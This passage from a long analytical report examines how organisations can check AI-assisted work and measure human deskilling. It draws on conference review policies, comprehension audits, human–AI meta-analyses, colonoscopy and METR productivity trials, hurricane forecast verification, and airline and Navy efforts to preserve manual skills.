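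However, this analysis is a poor test of whether people catch errors. Anthropic verified success by signs such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's approval, and work containing the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would often have shown all three. The measure of expertise is also partly circular, because an AI model rated users by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected it. People do these things when a session is going well.

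### What people still have to check

Even a perfect proof checker can only confirm that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets the specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. A proof checker can't supply that requirement, because it depends on what the person wanted.

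Choosing a specification takes knowledge of the problem, but not necessarily the ability to write the program. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and spots an unusual case it handles wrongly at the end of the month. Being unable to code does this accountant no harm. But the accountant presumably learned those rules by reconciling accounts, and a successor who has always left that to AI may not know which cases are unusual. The skill people need to check delegated work may therefore differ from the skill needed to do it, but AI can also take over the practice that teaches people how to check.

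Checking is hardest when no test exists and the results take years to appear. A research director who chooses between two AI-written proposals won't soon know whether the choice was right, and may never know what the rejected proposal would have achieved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* classes open-ended research as a task that requires either a highly trusted system or expensive human oversight. People have to rely on their judgement for such work, and they get few chances to notice if it is deteriorating.

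Experts can also come to understand work that AI has done. In autumn 2026, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz worked with several leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra to study OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about the limits of efficient approximation. She then explained the proof in two whiteboard talks. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, judged that she probably understood it as well as anyone. But she and the specialists had spent years working on such problems without AI, so their success doesn't show that a generation trained with AI could do the same.

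### Testing understanding directly

STOC has begun to test whether authors understand the papers they submit. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. It now limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions under their authors' names, and requires a video with each one. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantial use.

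STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video in which an author spends 20 to 30 minutes on screen explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a submission for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

The main purpose is to make STOC's meetings useful to researchers, not to catch wrong proofs. Useful meetings require speakers who can answer questions about their results and suggest what to work on next, and a correct proof doesn't guarantee that they can do either. Human understanding can therefore be worth testing even when a machine has checked the work.

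A video is an imperfect test of understanding. Authors had two weeks between the deadlines for papers and videos, enough time to learn a script written by AI, and viewers cannot ask questions during a recording. A shy author may also understand a proof well but explain it badly. If the conference received as many papers as it expected, watching all the videos would take 400 to 800 hours, or roughly four to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one of them watched each video. Theorists have also proposed that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their own papers. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which a candidate who has only memorised an explanation would struggle to answer.

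Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. In their "comprehension audits", independent experts would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. They would get little notice, so they couldn't learn the work just for the audit. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important aspect. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

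A company could discover a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of its work. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 99 percent chance of finding a failure, the company would need 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would.

Audits might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. But their paper doesn't show that teams who can explain their work catch more of the AI's mistakes. A company could test this by planting silent errors in code before review and comparing how many each team finds with its audit results.

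## Measuring a human–machine system against unaided people

Planting errors in an AI system's work shows how well people check it, but not whether people and AI together do better than either would alone. To find that out, an organisation needs results for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same kind of case, but everyday work provides only the last of these.

### Three results and what they show

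*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why it matters to measure people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews or to identify birds in photographs, and in both tasks the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with AI.

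| Comparison | What it shows | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | Whether AI helps people | +14 points | +9 points |
| Together against the AI alone | Whether people improve on the AI | −4 points | +17 points |
| The AI alone against people alone | Which is better without the other | +18 points | −8 points |

People working with the AI judged hotel reviews less accurately than the AI did alone. If accuracy were all that mattered, a manager should let the AI judge the reviews by itself and keep people involved in identifying birds. A manager who compared only assisted with unaided performance would miss this, because people did better with AI in both tasks and gained more from it on hotel reviews.

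Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over both people and AI "human–AI synergy". Augmentation may be enough where the law requires a doctor to sign every report, because the hospital cannot use the AI alone. A bank considering delegating more to the AI needs to know whether its staff improve on what the AI does alone. To judge whether it can fall back on unaided staff, it needs to know whether they meet the minimum standard for the job, however good the AI is.

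The result for the AI alone is often the easiest to get, because software can work through a year of old cases overnight. For some tasks, such as colonoscopy, there is no such result because the software cannot do the whole job. The result for unaided people is usually the hardest to get, since it takes staff time and goes out of date.

### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

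The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

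If that is right, deskilling would lower people's unaided performance and also make them worse at deciding when to accept the AI's advice. The experiments compared different people on different tasks, though, so they don't show what happens when the same people lose skill.

The AI in those experiments was mostly older systems that sorted or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a similar analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but still 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

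The shortfall is calculated from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone and so cannot show whether people added anything to it. The estimate may also be slightly too large, because picking the better of two scores after seeing both favours scores that were high by chance. This matters most when people and AI are about equally good.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the hotel example, in which people second-guessed a machine that was better than they were. But the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

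The results varied so widely between experiments that an organisation can't rely on the average to predict its own result. Most results also came from people who first used the system in the experiment. Staff who use a system every day may learn where it goes wrong, or they may lose skill.

### When the baseline moves

Baseline drift is a change in unaided performance over time, for example because people are losing skill. The Polish colonoscopy study, which compared unaided work before and after AI arrived, shows how much it can matter. In the months after the software arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of patients with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Compared with unaided work in the same period, AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But before the software arrived, the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. Compared with that earlier unaided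 rate, detection with AI was 3.1 points lower.

The first comparison estimates what patients would lose if the clinics switched the software off tomorrow. The second estimates whether patients are better off than before the clinics bought it. If the doctors had lost skill, the software would have been making up for only part of a loss it had caused, yet a manager looking only at current results would have seen a clear benefit.

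However, the patients also changed between the two periods, which affects the second comparison far more than the first. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the fall. If adenomas had become rarer among the patients, 28.4 percent would be too high a baseline, and the gain of 2.9 points would be the better estimate. In the later period, the patients examined with and without AI came from the same months, and the examination date determined whether AI was used.

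Both differences could also be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts, run from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5 for the first difference and from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 1.4 for the second. The figures illustrate how drift could mislead a hospital without proving that it did.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that drift has affected other research. They cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. If doctors in those trials used AI on some patients and not on others, their unaided work may have been worse than ordinary care before AI. Part of the 8.1-point difference would then come from a decline in the control group. Researchers could test this by comparing the control groups with the same doctors' results from before each trial. The Japanese study gives some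 reason to doubt this explanation, since its doctors switched between assisted and unaided work for three years without a decline.

Baselines can also rise over time. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 25 percent of patients before AI, and experience and better cameras have since raised their unaided rate to 28 percent. If they find adenomas in 30 percent of patients with AI, using the old baseline would put the software's contribution at five percentage points, when it adds only two.

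A hospital can separate changes in skill from changes in patients by having doctors read stored cases of known difficulty every year without AI. This works better for scans than for colonoscopy, because watching a recording doesn't test how well a doctor moves the camera. Doctors may also try harder when they know they are being tested, so the result shows their ability rather than their usual performance.

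### How many unaided cases are enough

Suppose a unit performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and keeps 5 percent of them, or 500, unaided. It wants to know whether its doctors' unaided detection has fallen from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as in Poland. By the usual standards, it needs an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of unaided cases it needs in each period is about

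*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of risk. The result is 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820 cases for each period. At 500 cases a year, the unit needs about 20 months for one period and more than three years for both. If skill declined gradually during that time, each period would average months of higher and lower skill, which would make the fall look smaller.

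The unit gets a quicker answer by comparing its unaided cases with its assisted ones. It has 19 assisted cases for every unaided one, so chance has little effect on the assisted rate, and the assisted group's term in the formula shrinks to a nineteenth of its size. Detecting a six-point gap takes roughly 400 to 470 unaided cases, depending on which group has the higher rate, and the unit needs ten or eleven months to collect them.

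But this comparison measures the current benefit of AI, not drift. If assisted and unaided detection both fell by six points, the gap between them would stay the same. Six points is also a large gap. To detect the 2.9-point gap seen in Poland, the unit would need about 1,700 unaided cases, which would take nearly three and a half years to collect.

The easiest way to measure drift is to keep records from before adopting AI. If the unit had recorded the results of all 10,000 unaided colonoscopies in its last year without AI, it would need only about 400 later ones to detect a six-point fall. An organisation that has already adopted AI everywhere can no longer collect these records.

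These calculations treat each case as independent, but cases seen by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The mix of doctors therefore has to stay about the same. In the Norwegian study, a change in that mix made the less experienced group appear to improve. If 20 doctors share 820 unaided cases, each has about 41, far too few to judge any one doctor.

### How METR's unaided group broke down

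Measuring a baseline also requires people willing to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had much more difficulty finding them in late 2025 than a few months earlier.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which studied 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. METR paid them $150 an hour and used screen recordings to check that they followed the rules.

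Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. The tools dated from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The developers' mistake still shows why unaided tasks are needed for comparison. Without them, METR would have had only the developers' impressions, which were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

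METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks off their lists to avoid doing them unaided. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

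The first trial's main safeguard was that developers had to define a task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This stopped them from giving the easier tasks to one condition, but not from leaving tasks out altogether. Some also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse, but it thought the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

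Developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). The trial was missing the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most, so METR concluded that the results probably underestimated the time saved.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports that direction of bias. AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped these the most, which raised the overall saving from 6 to about 20 percent. Because these assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect and nobody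 timed the missing tasks, the 20 percent figure only suggests how much the bias might matter.

Withheld tasks also make it harder to detect deskilling. If developers leave out the work they would struggle to do alone, the remaining unaided tasks are easier than usual, and unaided performance looks better than it is. But some of the apparent improvement between the trials could come from developers having become slower without AI. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which might describe lost skill or a dislike of slow work. METR's trials compared work with and without AI but did not track the same developers' unaided skill.

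METR has tried other methods that don't need an unaided group. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. A survey is easy to run, but it relies on the same kind of impressions that were wrong in 2025.

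*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, so nobody could withhold a task. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the pilot measures the newer model's advantage over the older one and can't show how much better people perform with AI than without it.

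### Choosing the cases and keeping AI out

Other researchers have met similar problems. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. Most such studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign access to AI at random.

The researchers defined working "without AI" in different ways. Some let the comparison group search the web or use other software, and some gave it access to human experts. Becker and colleagues banned code completion by language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. An organisation that keeps an unaided group therefore has to write down which tools that group may use.

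It also has to keep that list up to date as companies add AI to ordinary software. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison changes so gradually that nobody notices. If the search engine starts writing answers, an office may think its staff have kept their research skills when the supposedly unaided group is getting help from AI.

Covert use has a similar effect. One interviewee pointed out that control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas people told not to use a chatbot can easily open one. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25 to 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway. If assisted work is really six points better, but a quarter of the supposedly unaided cases secretly get the full benefit of AI, the measured gap shrinks to 4.5 points. The colonoscopy unit would then need about 750 cases instead of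 400 to detect it, and would still underestimate the benefit of AI.

The interviewees suggested blocking AI websites, issuing restricted laptops, keeping the two groups apart and designing incentives to follow the rules. Some offered an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their results. But people may be most tempted to cheat on the cases they find hardest, and excluding those would make unaided work look better. A safer main analysis keeps every case in its randomly assigned group and uses the admissions to estimate how much cheating narrowed the gap between the groups.

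The unaided cases should also be chosen at random, before anyone has looked at them. If doctors can switch the AI on when they are unsure, the assisted group will include more of the difficult cases, and the software will look worse than it is. Unaided performance will look better than it is if they practise unaided on easy cases. Assigning whole days, as the Polish clinics did, makes it harder to decide case by case who gets the AI, but staff who know the schedule could still book complicated cases on days with AI.

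A phased introduction avoids taking AI away from anyone. A company that cannot install a system in all its offices at once can draw lots for the order, and the offices still waiting serve as the unaided group. One interviewee thought that researchers and companies were neglecting this opportunity. The comparison ends when the last office gets the system, so it can measure the early benefit of AI but not the slow loss of skill that might follow.

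### Withholding a helpful tool

People assigned to an unaided group may get worse service than everyone else. The Polish trial had ethical approval to waive patients' consent, partly because the software was an approved device that added little risk. Budzyń and colleagues considered it acceptable to examine patients with or without AI because both were part of routine care. That argument weakens as evidence grows that a tool helps, and it fails once examination without AI falls below the accepted standard.

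If AI raises adenoma detection by 2.9 percentage points, the unit that does 500 unaided colonoscopies a year would miss adenomas in about 15 patients that it would have found with AI. At the 8.1 points found in the randomised trials, the number would be about 40. Adenomas are not cancers, and a later examination may find the missed ones. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women with AI support than with standard reading. A unit that used standard reading for 500 women a year would therefore find 0.7 fewer cancers annually, or about seven fewer in a decade.

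These patients are left worse off so that the hospital can look after others better, which is hard to justify if the group is too small to produce a useful result. A unit that withheld AI from only 100 patients a year would need more than eight years to collect the 820 cases in the earlier example. It would harm fewer people each year but would learn almost nothing in time to act on it. It would do better to pool its cases with other hospitals or use stored scans.

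With scans, a hospital can often measure unaided performance without withholding the AI. The doctor records a finding, then sees the AI's marks before making the final decision. But the first reading may be less careful than a truly unaided one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. If the first reading is less careful, the baseline will be too low and the AI will appear more useful than it is.

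In software, the main drawback of working without AI is usually the extra time it takes. METR's developers avoided unaided work even though it put no one's health at risk. An employer can pay for that time, but METR's experience suggests that this is getting more expensive. In its report on the 2026 survey, METR notes that trials may cost more as people need more extra effort to do tasks without AI.

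### Forecasters against their models

Weather services have routinely compared people with machines for a long time. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After each season, it scores these official forecasts and computer models' forecasts of the same storms against what happened. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025.

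The official forecast is the result of people and machines together, since forecasters study the models before deciding. Each model's forecast is a machine alone. There is no result for people alone. As a baseline, the centre uses CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that predicts a storm's path from its current movement and the behaviour of past storms. It defines skill as the percentage improvement on that baseline:

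skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

Here *e*_b is the baseline's error and *e*_f is the forecast's. If CLIPER5 misses a storm's position by 200 nautical miles and the official forecast misses it by 56, the forecast's skill is 72 percent. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts reached that level at 48 and 60 hours ahead.

CLIPER5 was built from data on storms up to 2004 and has not changed since, so it cannot lose skill as people can. When its errors rise, the season's storms were probably harder to predict. A hospital could make a similar check by running the same old version of its software on each year's scans. If unaided doctors began finding fewer cancers and the old version did too, the patients had probably changed. If the old version still found as many as before, the doctors would be the likelier cause.

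Some critics have argued that the centre should judge its forecasters against an average of the models instead of CLIPER5. Cangialosi and colleagues defend CLIPER5 as a measure of how difficult storms are to forecast. From 1990 to 2009, its errors accounted for 67 percent of the year-to-year variation in official errors for a storm's position 24 hours ahead, though only 23 percent at 120 hours. Their defence is reasonable for short-range forecasts over a whole season. But beating CLIPER5 doesn't show that forecasters improve on modern models. The critics' comparison, which the centre also publishes, is the right one for that.

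The centre first used AI weather models in its operations in the 2025 season, after testing them with partners (National Weather Service, 2026). Older models solve equations for atmospheric physics or use simple statistics, while AI models learn patterns from large amounts of past weather data. Official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths were more accurate than the established models, including those that average several others, but Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

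That could have been a problem of timing, because forecasters could not know in advance that a new model would be the best. By 2026 they had a season of results, and the centre had added DeepMind's model to some of the averages its forecasters use (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). By September the model was still predicting storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to the meteorologist Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. People and machines together have therefore done worse than the best machine alone at predicting a storm's path, as in the average experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

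Forecasters have done better on other measures. In 2025, official forecasts were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts of a storm's path four or five days ahead were also notably consistent from one forecast to the next, which helps people plan. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, The Straits Times reports. A model with a smaller average error might be a worse guide for an evacuation if its predicted landfall kept moving.

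AI has also made it harder for forecasters to know why a prediction is right. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), said that not knowing the reason "makes us a little uncomfortable". Forecasters can still learn how far to trust such a model, because they can compare its predictions with each storm's actual path within days. A hospital can't make the same comparison for adenomas that both the doctor and the software missed, because it has no record of them.

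## How airlines, the US Navy and Toyota have kept manual skill

Airline pilots get much less regular practice than hurricane forecasters, who issue a new forecast every six hours. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials estimated that pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time. Airlines therefore have to arrange for pilots to practise flying by hand.

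The US Navy and Toyota have also returned some work from machines to people. The Navy wanted a fallback in case satellite navigation failed, and Toyota wanted workers who understood its production lines well enough to improve them.

### What the rules require of pilots

Under the US federal regulation *Pilot qualification* (eCFR), an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, or asks for further manoeuvres first.

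Captains must also pass a proficiency check every 12 months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, and must have passed a check or completed a simulator course within the past six months. The eCFR's *Training Program* requires the course to include at least four hours at the controls. The FAA approves each airline's training programme and can order changes to it. An airline may let pilots who progress quickly skip some scheduled training hours, but not at any training base where those pilots failed 20 percent of their checks in the past six months.

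These rules don't guarantee that anyone tests a pilot's unaided performance. The recent-practice rule doesn't specify how much of each takeoff or landing the pilot must fly by hand. Pilots may use automation for many of the manoeuvres in the proficiency checks, so a pass can partly reflect how well they fly with its help. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

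### Hand control and the thinking behind it

A pilot flying without automation has to control the aircraft by hand, keep track of its position, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these abilities separately. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

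The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. During the arrival, the stage before the final approach to the runway, any increase in significant errors when they flew by hand rather than with the autopilot was small enough to be due to chance. The same was true without the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, although only two of the 16 ever practised without it. They did worse in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

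The pilots had much more trouble with navigation and instrument failures. Casner and colleagues turned off the computer that normally manages the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. In other tests, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly disabled the failure warnings.

| Task | Pilots who made the error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
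| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Staying at the right altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning with all airspeed readings wrong | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what to do next. They noticed nearly every instrument failure but often didn't work out the cause. Five pilots with the faulty altimeter never compared it with the others in the cockpit and strayed from their altitude.

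This resembles the pattern in experiments on skill decay, where mental skills faded more than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Deskilling is a plausible explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots said they had trained extensively with radio beacons and none still practised with them. It is a less certain explanation for the pilots' trouble handling instrument failures, because three of the 16 didn't recall much training in that.

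Pilots may keep more skill if they follow what the automation is doing. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Paying attention over the years may have preserved the more attentive pilots' skills, or their attention during the study may have helped them navigate better.

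### Pilots who rarely land

Other researchers have found that pilots who get little practice fly less well by hand. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the second pilots in the cockpit. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, so the results don't depend on who felt confident enough to volunteer. In the simulator, the autopilot failed during the approach, and each pilot had to land by hand using only basic instruments.

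Seven of the captains (26 percent) strayed further from the correct path than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the first officers (7 percent). The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, against 16.6 for the first officers. At that rate, a captain would make about ten landings in 90 days, more than three times the US minimum. The legal minimum may therefore be too low to keep hand flying up to standard.

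The captains were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had practised different things in their recent simulator sessions. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, separated some of these influences by studying 126 randomly selected pilots, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested extra training for long-haul crews, or moving pilots between the two kinds of flying more often.

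These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they seem to. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the instrument's needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues set the limit about half as far. A pilot out of practice might exceed the stricter limit while staying within the looser one. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, who may have been better than average.

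How often pilots say they fly by hand is a poor guide to their skill. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. According to the auditors' summary, 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 required by the FAA's standard.

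### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded in 2012 that ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. The investigators also pointed to confusing cues in the cockpit and to the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The lack of training is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, because the pilots had not been taught the skill.

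In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit the ground short of a runway in San Francisco. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's summary of the US investigators' report, the crew misunderstood the aircraft's automation, let the speed fall because they weren't monitoring it properly, and failed to abandon the landing correctly. If the pilots had noticed the falling speed early enough, they would probably have needed only ordinary skill to correct it.

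Both crews misjudged what was happening to their aircraft, so the poor manual flying that Haslbeck and colleagues see in these accidents is only part of the explanation. More practice at holding a steady course by hand would not necessarily have prevented those misjudgments. The auditors cite an older study of 37 US airline accidents in which investigators found monitoring errors in 31.

### A decade of advice on hand flying

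In January 2013, the FAA began encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Its voluntary guidance, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), cited an increase in handling errors and recommended practice on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

Three years later, the Inspector General reported that the FAA didn't know whether airlines had followed it. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found only two that analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew. None of the nine specified how much manual flying pilots had to do in their first simulator training. The FAA's figure of 90 percent was an estimate that nobody had checked against industry-wide data.

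The FAA had by then adopted stricter training rules, which took effect in 2019. Pilots now have to practise arrivals and departures by hand, as well as stalls, unreliable airspeed readings and other emergencies. For everyday flights, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, when conditions allowed. It advised airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, without scientific evidence for them.

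The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats that advice and explains how to test the thinking involved in hand flying. A pilot who takes over just before landing, with the aircraft already lined up and its wheels down, demonstrates hand control but little planning, so the FAA recommends testing the whole approach, starting from the descent. It also recommends including unexpected problems, because a pilot's performance on a rehearsed exercise may not show how they would handle a different one.

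European regulators are more cautious about practice with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise flying by hand on commercial flights. It also recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to check whether hand flying leads to more or larger deviations, and adjust their policies accordingly.

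The FAA's warning about quotas shows how little anyone knows about the right amount of practice. European airlines could help researchers find out because their policies differ so much. According to EASA, some require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Researchers could give pilots from both groups the same unannounced simulator test. They would have to allow for other differences between the airlines, but they wouldn't need to change how anyone flies.

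### Why the US Navy went back to the stars

In celestial navigation, a sailor works out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon. The US Navy gradually stopped teaching this method as electronic navigation replaced it. Its officer training programme at civilian universities dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy followed in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, dates the Academy's decision to 1998. The fleet ended its training in 2006.

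The Navy brought back celestial navigation mainly because it feared that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation or hack a ship's computers. "The problem is, there's no backup," an Academy instructor said in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The Navy resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, and was at that time rebuilding a programme for enlisted sailors.

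The head of the Navy ordered that celestial navigation be returned to the officers' curriculum, and the Navy added it to the manual of skills required of every new officer so that it would not be cut again the next time someone needed room in the timetable. The teachers had to start almost from scratch. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when one of them asked a class of 20 whether anyone had ever found their position by the stars, one student half-heartedly raised a hand and another hesitated.

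The new course at the Academy lasted three hours. Nearly 600 students a year also got some practical experience on summer voyages, according to the U.S. Navy. These figures don't measure how accurately the students could find a ship's position afterwards. Three hours is enough to introduce the method but unlikely to produce a dependable navigator. A ship needs only a few people who can take over, so the earlier training for navigators probably did more to provide a fallback.

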